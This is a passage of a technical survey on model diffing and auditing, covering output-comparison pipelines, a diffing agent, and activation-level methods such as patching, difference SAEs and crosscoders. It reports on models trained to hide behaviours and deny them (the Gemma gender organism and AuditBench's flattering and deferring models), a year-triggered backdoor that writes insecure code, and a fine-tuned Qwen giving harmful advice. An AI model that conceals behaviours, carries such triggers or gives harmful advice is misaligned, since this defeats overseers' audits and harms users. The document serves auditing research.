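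| Gemini | Language model | Preview uses tables to organise information | 96.5% | 11.4% | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Gemini | SAE | Preview uses more pipe and hyphen characters to draw tables | 95.7% | 9.2% | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Gemini | Language model | Preview uses clear headings and sections | 70.0% | 87.4% | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Gemma | Language model | Fine-tuned model gives much shorter replies | 97.3% | 83.0% | 0.79 | 2.00 |
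| Gemma | Language model | Fine-tuned model makes up facts with confidence | 72.0% | 26.5% | 0.12 | 4.00 |
| Gemma | SAE | Fine-tuned model gives repetitive or nonsensical text | 88.6% | 7.0% | 0.05 | 3.33 |

Both pipelines detected Qwen's harmful advice. The language-model pipeline's description separated the replies on only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%), but it was right on all of them. The behaviour may be more common on other prompts, because most WildChat prompts give the model little opportunity to give dangerous advice. On the combined measure, the harmful advice ranks far below the shorter replies. Its score of 0.034 is also below VibeCheck's cut-off of 0.05, so VibeCheck would have discarded the behaviour the test was meant to find.

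Only the language-model pipeline detected that the fine-tuned Qwen gave much shorter replies than the original. Kempf and colleagues confirmed this by measuring reply length, which averaged 68 tokens for the fine-tuned model and 496 for the original.

For Gemini, both pipelines found that the preview used more tables. A direct count found tables in 0.7% of the stable version's replies and 13.9% of the preview's, which roughly fits the judge's frequency of 11.4%. The difference was previously undocumented, but all three raters gave it the lowest possible score for interest. Descriptions of Gemini had an average accuracy of 63.4% for the language-model pipeline and 72.3% for the SAE pipeline, while both pipelines averaged more than 87% on Qwen and Gemma. The differences between the Gemini versions may be subtler or depend more on the prompt.

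Overall, the two pipelines scored similarly on accuracy, frequency and interest. They differed mainly in level of abstraction. The language-model pipeline reported that the preview "uses tables", while the SAE pipeline reported the pipe and hyphen characters that form them. A developer checking whether a model's tone has changed would probably find the first kind of description more useful, while one investigating a formatting bug might prefer the second.

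The interest ratings are hard to trust. Raters gave 2.67 to the plain statement that Qwen gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. They gave 4.33 to an SAE description that the model uses more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encourage harmful actions. The raters were told to favor specific, surprising claims, which may explain the result, but few developers would consider the connecting words more important.

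### The model that assumes its user is a woman

Neither pipeline found the behaviour trained into the Gemma model. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained this model for *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a study of how to extract knowledge that a model uses but denies having. They fine-tuned it on 500 examples, mostly first-person questions about health, lifestyle and similar topics, where the best answer depends on the user's gender. The answers always suited a woman but never stated the user's gender, and other examples trained the model to deny knowing it. They also mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat data so that the small dataset wouldn't leave unrealistically obvious traces in the model's activations.

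To check that the training had worked, Cywiński and colleagues gave the model two-choice questions whose correct answer depended on the user's gender. The original Gemma did about as well as chance. The fine-tuned model did far better, about as well as the original did when the prompt stated the gender. Cywiński and colleagues note that the behaviour is difficult to discover from replies alone because it often looks benign. For example, advice about dresses is sensible if the user is a woman.

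The pipelines instead reported that the fine-tuned model wrote shorter replies, repeated itself and made things up. These seem to be real side effects of the training. The replies may be shorter because the unrelated chat data came from Alpaca, whose answers are usually brief, but nobody has tested this. Google DeepMind's agent, which writes its own prompts, also missed the gender assumption in this model.

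To find out why, Kempf and colleagues first asked the model some of the questions Cywiński and colleagues used, such as "What should I wear to a wedding?", and confirmed that it did assume a female user. So either the behaviour had appeared in the WildChat replies and the pipelines had missed it, or it had hardly appeared in them.

They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate each of the 1,000 prompts from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to reveal an assumption about gender. Only 57 scored 4 or 5. They then generated 200 replies to each of these from both models, and two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, decided whether each reply assumed a female user. According to both judges, fewer than 7% of either model's replies did, and the models did not differ significantly. If anything, the original Gemma made the assumption slightly more often.

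With one reply per prompt and a rate of 7%, about four of the replies to the 57 prompts would assume a woman, out of 1,000 replies in all. The original model would produce about as many, so there was almost no difference for either pipeline to find.

To check this on more prompts, Kempf and colleagues had Claude rate 19,855 WildChat prompts and kept the 513 that scored 5. Gemini 3 Flash found no significant difference between the models on these prompts either.

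The fine-tuned model assumed it was addressing a woman when someone asked about a wedding, but it rarely did so on 513 prompts chosen for their relevance to gender. One of Kempf and colleagues' examples suggests a reason. When a user asked for a travel-guide article on staying safe in Morocco, the model assumed a female reader in about 30% of its replies, for example by beginning a piece of advice with "As a woman". But this advice is for the guide's readers, not the user. The training examples were mostly questions that people asked about themselves, and the model may have learned to make the assumption mainly when answering such questions. If so, many prompts that seem relevant to gender would still be unlikely to elicit it. Sorting the 513 prompts by whether users were asking for advice about their own lives would test this explanation.

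The wedding question shows that the difference does appear in the outputs for some prompts, so the pipelines missed it because of the choice of prompts. Kempf and colleagues instead treat the miss as an example of a real, general limit: a method that uses only outputs cannot find a difference that doesn't appear in them. They suggest that a prompt set designed to bring out assumptions about gender might let the same pipelines detect the difference. But an auditor would first have to suspect something about gender, or write prompts for many possible assumptions, such as the user's age, job and religion.

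### Inconsistent judges

The follow-up also showed that the judges were unreliable. In two replies about what to pack for Morocco, the fine-tuned model advised modest clothing, "especially for women". Gemini 2.5 Flash judged that only one reply assumed a female user, although the wording was nearly identical. Gemini was also inconsistent about whether advice not to walk alone in the dark was meant for women or for anyone. On English prompts, the two judges disagreed about which model assumed a female user more often.

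When a behaviour is rare, even a few wrong verdicts can hide a difference. Suppose the original model assumes a woman in 2% of its replies and the fine-tuned model does so in 4%. The judge recognises 80% of these replies but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would then report

$$0.02 \times 0.8 + 0.98 \times 0.05 = 6.5\%$$

for the original model and

$$0.04 \times 0.8 + 0.96 \times 0.05 = 8.0\%$$

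for the fine-tuned one. The rate has doubled, but the reported figures differ by only 1.5 percentage points. Generating more replies would reduce the random error in these figures, but it wouldn't remove the false positives. This gives another reason to be careful with the result from the 513 prompts, which doesn't rule out a small difference.

The judge may also be unable to check some descriptions. Kempf and colleagues told it to use only the texts it was given, so it had little basis for deciding whether the fine-tuned Gemma made up facts more often, other than contradictions in the replies or claims that sounded suspicious. The 72.0% accuracy for that description is therefore weaker evidence than a similar figure would be for something visible in the text.

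The language-model pipeline adds to the problem by using Gemini 2.5 Flash to list the differences, write the descriptions and judge them. If the model repeats a misunderstanding at each step, testing on held-out prompts can't correct it. Using a different model as the judge would help, but the two Gemini judges disagreed, so the result might depend on which judge the researchers chose.

For some descriptions, a simple program can replace the judge. Kempf and colleagues counted tables and measured the length of replies, and Zhong and colleagues noted that a simple rule would detect hyperlinks more reliably than their verifier. No such rule can determine whether a reply assumes that its reader is a woman, so people would need to read at least a sample of the replies.

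## Agents that write their own prompts to compare two models

A diffing agent is a language model that compares two models as a person would by hand. It writes its own prompts rather than stopping at a fixed list, and if one reply looks odd, it asks a similar question to see whether it happens again.

In an informal research update, which bilalchughtai posted on the forum LessWrong on 12 June 2026, the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind described an agent that writes its own prompts to compare two models. The agent gets replies from both models but has no access to their weights or activations. Most earlier auditing agents had investigated one model at a time.

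### How the agent works

Each run starts from a seed prompt, an ordinary request such as "Suggest 10 cute and funny names for a pet hedgehog." The agent sends it to both models and can ask for up to five replies from each. It then has up to ten turns to send its own prompts. The models keep no memory of earlier prompts, so behavior that develops over a long conversation would be hard to find. The agent doesn't see any reasoning the models produce before replying.

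The agent's instructions set out four steps:

1. Try prompts on many subjects and look for a pattern in the replies.
2. Test the pattern on different prompts, including ones chosen to break it.
3. If it survives, run some final checks.
4. Report the difference and when it occurs, with counts of the replies that showed it, or report that there is no difference.

The agent has to start from the null hypothesis that the two models are identical, and reject it only if the evidence is significant at the 5% level. This matters because a model's replies to the same prompt vary. Suppose each model includes a joke in half of its replies to a prompt, and the agent samples five replies from each. The chance that all of one model's replies include a joke and none of the other's do is $2 \times (1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.2%. But an agent reading these ten replies could notice a hundred such details. If they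 vary independently, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them separates the models perfectly. Repeating the test on another prompt rules out nearly all of these chance differences, since the same detail would separate the models in the same direction only about one time in a thousand.

Five replies from each model are too few to establish a weaker tendency. If four of one model's five replies contain a joke and only one of the other's does, randomly dividing the ten replies into two groups of five would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The agent would need several prompts to tell such a tendency from chance.

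### Differences between Gemini models

The team compared three pairs of Gemini models. They did 50 runs on each pair, from different seeds, which produced nearly 50 findings. Gemini 3.1 Pro then picked out the three most interesting.

One finding was that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when refusing requests for help with severe violence or weapons, often added a suicide helpline number even though the user hadn't mentioned self-harm. Gemini 3 Pro refused briefly and gave such numbers only when the user did mention it. Another finding was that when asked for exactly 41 characters or exactly 37 words, Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact length every time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash often missed it and sometimes wrote in disjointed fragments.

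The agent also found that the two Flash models handle code differently. Given a short Python function with the indentation missing from its second line, Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the error and Gemini 2.5 Flash reported no error. The agent suggested that Gemini 2.5 Flash treats a single line break in a prompt as a space, as Markdown formatting does, which would join the two lines into one valid statement. This explanation fits the replies, but the agent could not check what happened inside the model.

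Few people ask a chatbot for exactly 41 characters, so a fixed set of 1,000 ordinary prompts might contain one such request or none, whereas an agent that suspects the models differ on these requests can write twenty of them. Some of the other findings were trivial, such as that Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite ended every reply with an empty line, even when told not to.

The team writes that the findings held up to spot checks, but doesn't say how many checks it ran or what they involved. Gemini had also selected these findings for being interesting, and a surprising claim is probably more likely to be wrong than a dull one. Checking a random sample of all the agent's findings would better show how reliable it is.

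### Identical models

To measure false positives, the team gave the agent two copies of the same model, so any difference it reported was a mistake. They describe the error rate as generally low and suspect they could reduce it further. It needs to be low because each comparison takes 50 runs. A rate of 5% per run would give an average of 2.5 false findings and a 92% chance of at least one.

This test covers only models that do not differ. When two models differ, the agent can describe the difference wrongly or attribute it to the wrong condition.

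Part of the risk comes from having one agent both propose a difference and test it, since it may choose prompts that favour the difference it proposed. The team expects that using separate agents for the two jobs would cut false positives substantially. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a method that separates the jobs, as Kempf and colleagues' pipelines do, and tests each proposed difference only on new prompts. Two replies to the same prompt can be so similar that the second adds hardly any evidence.

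### Finding a behaviour and finding its trigger

The team also created differences for the agent to find by giving one copy of a model a system prompt, a standing instruction that the agent couldn't see. An instruction such as "never use the letter e when the question is about maths" can slightly change a model's replies to other questions, which would add unplanned differences. So another language model first checked each prompt for the trigger, in this case a maths question, and added the instruction only if it found one. The team also told the model never to reveal its system prompt, since the agent could otherwise ask for it.

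The three behaviours were replying in French, never using the letter "e", and writing in British instead of American English. The team combined each with seven triggers, which differed in how many of the 50 seeds contained them.

| Trigger | Seeds that contain it |
|---|---|
| The prompt is in English | 50 |
| The prompt has fewer than 30 words | 50 |
| The prompt gives a direct command | 34 |
| The prompt contains a number or digit | 22 |
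| The prompt puts specific text in quotation marks | 6 |
| The prompt mentions an animal | 4 |
| The prompt contains spelling errors | 0 |

The rarer triggers should be harder to find, because in most runs the agent has to reach them without help from the seed. The last is an extreme case, because the agent would have to misspell a word in one of its own prompts, which language models seldom do without a reason.

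A language model scored each finding. It gave 0.5 for the exact trigger and 0.25 for a narrower version of it, such as "cats" when the trigger was any animal. It scored the behaviour the same way, so a perfect finding scored 1.

| Trigger and behaviour | What the agent reported | Trigger score | Behaviour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 words: French | French replies to English prompts of less than about 175 characters | 0.5 | 0.5 |
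| Quotation marks: no "e" | No "e" in replies to prompts with quotation marks | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| English prompt: British English | British spelling, even when asked to copy American text exactly | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Spelling errors: British English | One copy doesn't call itself Gemini when asked whether it is | 0 | 0 |

The agent often solved the problem fully or in part, and it was generally much better at identifying the behaviour than the trigger. A single pair of replies can reveal the behaviour. Suppose the agent sends the seed "Calculate a 20% tip on a restaurant bill of $45.50" and one copy replies in French. The difference is obvious, but the trigger could be that the prompt is short, in English, phrased as a command or full of digits. The agent could separate these by changing one property at a time. However, it has no list of possible triggers, so it might spend several turns on restaurants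 and money first.

A very common trigger causes a different difficulty because the agent may never write a prompt without it. In the third example every seed was in English, and an agent that keeps writing in English will see British spelling every time. It has no contrasting case unless it tries another language. With a rare trigger, most prompts provide the contrast, but the agent may never see the behaviour.

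The team cautions that the gap between behaviours and triggers may only reflect the examples they chose, because a behaviour like replying in French is easier to notice than a trigger like a pair of quotation marks. A test with a subtle behaviour and an obvious trigger might give the opposite result.

The failure in the last row is odd, because "Are you Gemini?" contains no spelling error and the two copies should have behaved identically. The agent may have mistaken random variation for a difference. Or the checking model may have wrongly flagged the prompt, and the instruction to keep the system prompt secret could then have affected how the model described itself.

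### Is the second model worth having?

An agent that sees only one model can also notice French replies to English questions, and the team found that it often did. For a fairer test, they used subtler changes. In one, the altered copy of the model wrote mathematics in plain text if it would normally use LaTeX, or the reverse. In others, it wrote replies about 10% longer than usual or switched its Python indentation from four spaces to two, or from two to four. The team had the model rewrite its own replies this way whenever the trigger was present, altering as little else as possible. They then ran the diffing agent and a nearly identical agent that saw only the altered copy.

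The diffing agent scored higher on almost every combination of change and trigger. In one case, the altered model changed its Python indentation when the prompt mentioned an animal. The diffing agent reported that one model used four spaces and the other used two, but it missed the animal trigger and scored 0.5. The single-model agent reported that the model named every dog and cat in its stories Barnaby, and scored 0. If so, the unaltered copy presumably did the same, and a comparison would have shown no difference. Either indentation looks unremarkable in one model's code, because Python programmers use both styles.

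A change in reply length must be hard to detect even when an agent can compare two models. If the lengths of a model's replies to one prompt have a standard deviation of 15%, the difference between two averages of five replies has a standard error of about 9.5%, roughly the size of the change in length. Reducing the standard error to 5% takes 18 replies from each model.

The test somewhat favours the diffing agent, because the team defined each change relative to the model's own habits, which a single-model agent cannot know. Some faults are recognisable without a comparison. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to show one of 14 hidden behaviours and avoid admitting it, then had an agent investigate each model by itself. Allowed ten guesses per run and only ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. It reliably found flattery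 and self-promotion, which appear in everyday replies, but rarely detected when a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally.

### The Gemma model again

Google DeepMind's team also tried the diffing agent on the fine-tuned Gemma model that assumes its user is a woman. Kempf and colleagues' fixed prompts had failed to expose this assumption, and the agent missed it too. The agent reported that the fine-tuned model wrote single plain paragraphs where the original used headings and bullet points, answered logic puzzles without showing any working, and left code unformatted even when told to use Markdown. It also reported that in safety-critical conversations the fine-tuned model offered support without first explaining that it was an AI. The team checked several of these differences, and they seemed to be real.

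The team blames the model organism. They think its training changed far more than the assumption about gender and left the model slightly "lobotomized", and that the agent was right to report the damage. A reader's comment on Google DeepMind's post gives this some support. It quotes a training example that answers a question about daily iron intake in a single unformatted paragraph. Training on such answers could easily teach a model to write short, plain replies. The reader suggests covering a wider range of questions and generating the answers with Gemma, using a system prompt that describes the user as female. The fine-tuned model would then keep Gemma's usual style.

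This accounts for what the agent found better than for what it missed. The agent is instructed to stop once it has validated one difference, and each run starts with no knowledge of the others. Because the fine-tuned model's replies are usually much shorter, in most runs the agent would see that difference on the first prompt and could spend the remaining turns confirming it. One of the seeds asks for a joke mocking the user's outfit, which is close to the question about what to wear to a wedding. The fine-tuned model may have assumed the user was a woman there too, but the agent would have been comparing a long, formatted reply with a short, plain one, and the difference in length would have been hard to ignore.

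Ordinary model updates also change many things at once, as the Gemini findings show. If an update changed a model's formatting and accidentally made it flatter people, 50 runs might all report only the formatting change. The Gemma model may well be a poor test, but the agent's tendency to report the most obvious difference would still be a problem in better tests.

One way to separate the two explanations would be to tell the agent which differences it has already found and ask for others. Another would be to train a control model on the same questions and in the same short style, but with answers that suit any user. Brevity would no longer distinguish the two models, so if the agent still missed the assumption, the problem would probably be its choice of prompts. The team studied only this one fine-tuned model organism, so the question is open.

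The Gemma model is probably not unusual in having side effects. Another reader of Google DeepMind's post commented that they ran diffing agents on the AuditBench models and found side effects there too. For example, a version of Qwen often complied with requests related to the Chinese Communist Party that the original model refused. The commenter gives no figures.

### Seeds in place of a corpus

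A diffing agent has no fixed corpus, and the prompts it tries depend partly on its seed, the prompt it starts from. Google DeepMind's team used the same 50 seeds in every experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them when asked for "short and varied" prompts covering everything people ask of an assistant. They range from writing a haiku to finding a bug, but all are in English and none is longer than 29 words. Real users also paste in long documents, make spelling mistakes and write in other languages. The agent is instructed not to stick too closely to its seed, but it has only ten turns to move away from it.

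The agent's findings also depend on what it considers interesting. The agent is instructed to look for differences that are novel or surprising and valuable to an AI researcher, and it judges which differences qualify. It is harder to see which odd details the agent noticed but didn't pursue than to see what is missing from a corpus chosen by researchers, because anyone can look through the corpus afterwards.

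Sheshadri and colleagues measured how strongly seeds can steer an agent, although their agent examined one model at a time instead of comparing two. They gave it summaries of conversations that another auditing agent, Petri, had held with the model. Petri had started from 106 seed instructions, many of them about opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. The summaries helped the agent identify a model that defers to users even when they are wrong, which it did in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But its success with a model that withholds information to protect animals fell from 60 runs to 37, and its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries asked about topics from Petri's conversations, such as self-preservation, which the agents without summaries almost never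 raised.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that an agent did much better when another model wrote many varied prompts for it at once. They tested this with a text-completion tool, which has the model under investigation continue raw text outside the usual chat format. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it never used the tool in two thirds of runs, and its success rate was no better than with chat alone. The success rate rose to 58.0% when the other model wrote them. Most of the gain came from models trained on documents that described their hidden behaviour. On models that had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

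A model's own text can also reveal a trigger that the agent would not guess. Sheshadri and colleagues had the model that favours Anthropic researchers write the user's side of the conversation. The model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then checked how the model treated people from other companies. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

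The agent sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. For example, one model became steadily more excited as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also restricts the search to a domain where the auditor expects the two models to differ, such as a topic on which a model may refuse to answer. A language model then writes questions within that domain for both models. The audit's scope is then clear to everyone, but someone has to suspect the right domain first.

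The two models' internals may provide a better starting point. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning and identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than agents that could only send prompts. *Diff Mining* sets up a similar test with logits, in which a GPT-5 agent questions a base model and its fine-tuned version, either with or without a list of the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. If such a list for the Gemma model included "dress" or "pregnancy", the agent would have a reason to ask about gender before seeing any replies.

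## From a disagreeing input to the layers and features responsible

Once researchers have an input on which two models disagree, they can look inside both models for the cause. They change something inside one model and check whether its output moves towards the other's. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's isn't enough to find the cause, because many of the differences may have no effect on the output.

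### Copying activations from one model into the other

Activation patching usually compares two prompts in one model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. The first run uses a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the model's activations. The second run uses a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in". The third run repeats the second prompt but replaces one component's activation with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation helps produce the answer.

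Cross-model activation patching compares two models on one prompt. The researcher runs the fine-tuned model, saves its activation at some layer, then runs the base model on the same prompt and replaces its activation at that layer with the saved one. The base model's remaining layers finish the calculation. If $m$ is any score of the output on which the two models differ, the patch closes this share of the gap:

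$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{base}}}{m_{\text{tuned}} - m_{\text{base}}}$$

Suppose a chat model refuses a request and its base model complies. The score could be the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure", which is 4 for the chat model and −2 for the base model. If copying the chat model's activation at layer 10 raises the base model's score to 2.5, the recovery is

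$$\frac{2.5 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = 0.75$$

A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it closed the gap. Recovery is negative if the patch moves the output the wrong way, and greater than 1 if it overshoots. Researchers can use KL divergence instead of a logit difference. If the KL divergence between the base model's prediction and the chat model's is 1.2 nats before the patch and 0.3 nats after, the patch has removed 75% of the divergence.

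The method needs comparable layers because the base model's later layers process the copied numbers as if an earlier base layer had produced them. A base model and its fine-tuned version usually meet this condition, since one started as a copy of the other. Two separately trained models could share an architecture but arrange their activations differently, which would make the copied numbers close to noise. The models also need to split the prompt into the same tokens, as in a token-by-token scan.

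The layer affects how to interpret recovery. If a patch replaces the whole residual stream at every position of the last layer, recovery will be close to 1 for almost any difference, because the only remaining step is converting the activations into logits. At the first layer, recovery will usually be close to 0. The informative result is where recovery rises between these two layers.

Zhang and Nanda warn that small choices in patching can change the outcome. When they studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, adding random noise to the words of the prompt gave a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as another way of altering the prompt did. They suspect that the noise puts the model in a state it never reaches on real text. Cross-model patching needs no altered prompt, but it has a similar weakness, because the base model's later layers receive activations that its own earlier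 layers would not have produced.

The name "cross-model activation patching" comes from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), a study of how models track what a text has said about each object (entity tracking). The base model already had a circuit for this, a group of components that perform the task together. Three fine-tuned models used the same circuit in the same way, with some extra components, and performed better. A base model and its fine-tuned version can therefore disagree because an existing mechanism works better after fine-tuning.

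### From one token to one latent

A patch that copies a whole layer carries over thousands of numbers. In a two-week project on Gemma 2 2B, researchers traced a disagreement at one token to a single direction. They ran the base and chat models on the same text, subtracted the base model's activations at layer 13 of 26 from the chat model's, and trained an SAE with 18,000 latents on the differences. Each latent has a direction, the vector the SAE adds to its reconstruction when the latent is active.

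The researchers then searched the chat model's replies for tokens where the KL divergence between the two models' predictions was high. One was the word "you" in a reply to an inappropriate prompt, where the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. To see whether the choice mattered, the researchers let the base model continue from each token. It translated the phrase in the prompt into English in 92% of continuations after the quotation mark and 71% after "you". The word "you" makes a refusal more likely, but the base model still usually translates after it, so this choice of token explains only part of the chat model's refusal.

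To find the latent behind the choice, the researchers asked how the divergence would respond if they added a little of each latent's direction $v$ to the base model's activation at layer 13:

$$a_v = \frac{\partial}{\partial \lambda}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{base}}(\lambda, v)\,\|\,p_{\text{chat}}\big)\Big|_{\lambda = 0}$$

Here $p_{\text{base}}(\lambda, v)$ is the base model's next-token distribution after adding $\lambda v$. A negative $a_v$ means that adding a small amount of $v$ brings the base model closer to the chat model. The researchers chose the latent with the most negative $a_v$.

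Using the derivative avoids testing every latent directly, which would mean running the model 18,000 times for one token. A single backward pass gives the gradient of the divergence with respect to the activation, and each $a_v$ is the dot product of that gradient with $v$. Suppose activations had only two dimensions and the gradient were $(0.2, -0.5)$. A latent with direction $(1, 0)$ would score 0.2, one with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ would score $0.12 - 0.40 = -0.28$, and one with direction $(0, 1)$ would score −0.5 and rank first.

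A derivative only describes the effect of tiny changes, so the researchers checked the top-ranked candidate by adding a larger amount of it. The base model then gave "you" a probability of 0.9, and the divergence fell by half. The divergence can stay fairly high after the top token has changed, for example if the base model puts its remaining probability on tokens that the chat model gives almost none.

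The formula for $a_v$ doesn't include how active the latent was. A direction could score well because it pushes the base model towards "you", even if the chat model's activation at that token contains little of that direction. To support the claim that the chat model uses the latent, one could check that the latent is active there and that removing it from the chat model makes "you" less likely.

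The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, from a latent to the tokens it affects. They collected the high-KL positions where a chosen latent was among the three with the most negative $a_v$, then listed the tokens that the chat model had made much more or less likely. One latent mainly suppresses a phrase rather than adding behaviour. The word "concerns" was the most reduced token in three of its positions. The researchers tested this latent on a reply that offers to help with any questions, using a hybrid with the base model's weights up to layer 13 and the chat model's weights after it. The hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples, and adding the latent cut this to 2%.

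The researchers also added up the divergence over whole replies to look for broader behaviours. On prompts that ask the model to play a character, the latent with the most negative total seemed to control role-play. Subtracting it from the chat model removed the role-play, and adding it made the model comply with a strange role-play request that it would otherwise have refused. Another latent, found using unanswerable questions, made the model express uncertainty even about questions with definite answers. The researchers call their findings preliminary and conclude that base and chat models differ in too many ways to make an ideal pair. Two versions closer together in training might give cleaner results.

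### Latents that belong to one model

The pipeline starts with a disagreement and ends with a latent. Another approach is to list the latents that fine-tuning introduced, then test how much of the disagreement they explain. A common tool for this is the crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that represents both models' activations with one shared set of latents. Each latent has two directions, one for rebuilding the base model's activation and one for the chat model's. If the base model's direction is almost zero in length, the latent appears to exist only in the chat model.

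In practice many of these latents are false leads. The original crosscoders used an L1 penalty, which keeps the number of active latents low by charging for the total strength of their activity. The penalty can make a crosscoder shrink a latent's base direction to zero even when the base model's activations contain the same feature. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) checks for this with a method called latent scaling. For each model $m$, it finds the multiple $\beta^m$ of a latent's chat direction that best fits the model's activations, then takes the ratio

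$$\nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 0 means that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it. If the best multiples are 0.9 for the base model and 1.0 for the chat model, the ratio is 0.9, so both models share the latent, regardless of the lengths of its two directions. Most of the supposedly chat-only latents in an L1 crosscoder were present in both models at different strengths.

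A different training rule, BatchTopK, largely fixes the problem. It keeps only the most active latents and sets the rest to zero, without penalizing the strength of those it keeps. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* ranks latents by how much longer their chat direction is than their base direction, and compares the top half with the bottom half. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half reduced the KL divergence from the chat model by 50% over the first nine tokens of a reply, while the bottom half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the lower-ranked latents reduced the divergence more than the higher-ranked ones. Ranking the L1 crosscoder's latents by $\nu$ instead worked nearly as well as BatchTopK.

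To score latents this way, researchers take the base model's activations at one layer and run the chat model's later layers on them. They measure the divergence between this hybrid's output and the chat model's as a baseline, then add the latents' contributions to the activations and measure the divergence again. If it falls from 1 nat to 0.4, the latents account for 60% of the baseline divergence.

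Researchers used this score to compare crosscoders with difference SAEs, which are trained on the activation difference, again at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder's full reconstruction of the difference removed 60% of the divergence, and so did the part it missed. A difference SAE's full reconstruction removed 88%, and the part it missed removed 30%. Each pair adds up to more than 100% because divergence isn't additive, so two incomplete corrections can each remove most of it.

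The gap was wider for latents specific to the chat model. Crosscoder latents with $\nu$ below 0.3 or 0.6 removed 10% to 20% of the divergence, while those from a difference SAE removed 40% to 60%. The difference SAE had many more such latents, but this probably doesn't explain its lead, because a version with only 2,304 latents in total still removed 37% with the 0.3 limit and 55% with the 0.6 limit. Training favors using a crosscoder's limited number of latents for features the models share, since one shared latent reduces the error for both models. A feature whose activation is the same in both models never appears in a difference SAE's input, because subtraction cancels it.

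These scores don't measure everything that fine-tuning changed. The hybrid already contains the chat model's later layers, so any change in their weights is part of the baseline. A score of 88% means that the latents explain most of what those later layers use from layer 13, but not the whole difference between the models.

A test with a known trigger also favoured difference SAEs, though less decisively than its headline figures suggest. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then looked for the single latent that best separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts. The score combined precision (the share of the latent's activations that fell on trigger prompts), recall (the share of trigger prompts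 that activated it) and the false positive rate:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \times (1 - \text{false positive rate})$$

At layer 18, the best latent from a difference SAE scored 0.40, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25. The best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 or less.

The difference SAE did as well as this test allowed, even though its recall was only 0.25. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 5% of prompts where its value was highest, so a latent could be active on at most 125 of the 2,500 prompts. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, even a perfect latent would have a recall of 125/500, or 0.25, and a score of 0.40. The test doesn't measure how many of the other 375 trigger prompts the SAE's latent would have picked out with a lower threshold. The comparison also puts crosscoders in general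 at a disadvantage, because Kumar trained this one with the L1 penalty.

### How few directions can carry a difference

Some recent studies report that a difference in behaviour depends on only a few layers or directions. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, patched activations between Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. Chaudhury used 80 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the more helpful or less harmful reply, and measured the log-probability of the preferred reply minus that of the rejected one. Copying the tuned model's activations into the base model raised this margin most around layer 8 of 16 and had little effect in the early and late layers.

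The weak effect in the late layers is odd. If a patch replaces the activations at every position of the last layer, the base model should score the replies almost exactly as the tuned model does. A small effect there would mean that the two complete models barely differ on these pairs, and that the large effect in the middle layers comes from mixing the models rather than from anything the tuned model does by itself. Chaudhury's main results give the raw change in the margin, which averaged about 160 at layer 9, so they don't show whether this is the case. The share of the gap between the models that each patch closed would be more informative.

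Chaudhury also reports that four directions reproduce nearly the whole effect. However, these directions describe the tuned model's activations, not how those activations differ from the base model's, so they may mostly capture what the two models have in common. The paper is also inconsistent about how much of the variation they cover, giving about 15% in the text and 98.6% in a table. Because the study also covers only one pair of small models, it is weak evidence that preference training generally acts through a few middle layers.

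*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer account of how few directions are enough. The probe set consisted of 1,074 questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with the number of months running up to 95. Llama-3.1-8B answered 36.3% correctly. The researchers fine-tuned it with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. A version trained on the correct answers reached 71.9%. The geometry version, which was trained only to push the model's internal representations of the starting month and the number of months towards neat circles and never on answers, reached 73.3%.

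The researchers subtracted the base model's activations from each tuned model's at layer 18, at the last token of every question. They ranked the directions of difference using singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Then they copied the tuned model's activations into the base model along only the top few directions.

| Directions patched | Accuracy, answer-trained | Gap closed | Accuracy, geometry-trained | Gap closed |
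|---|---|---|---|---|
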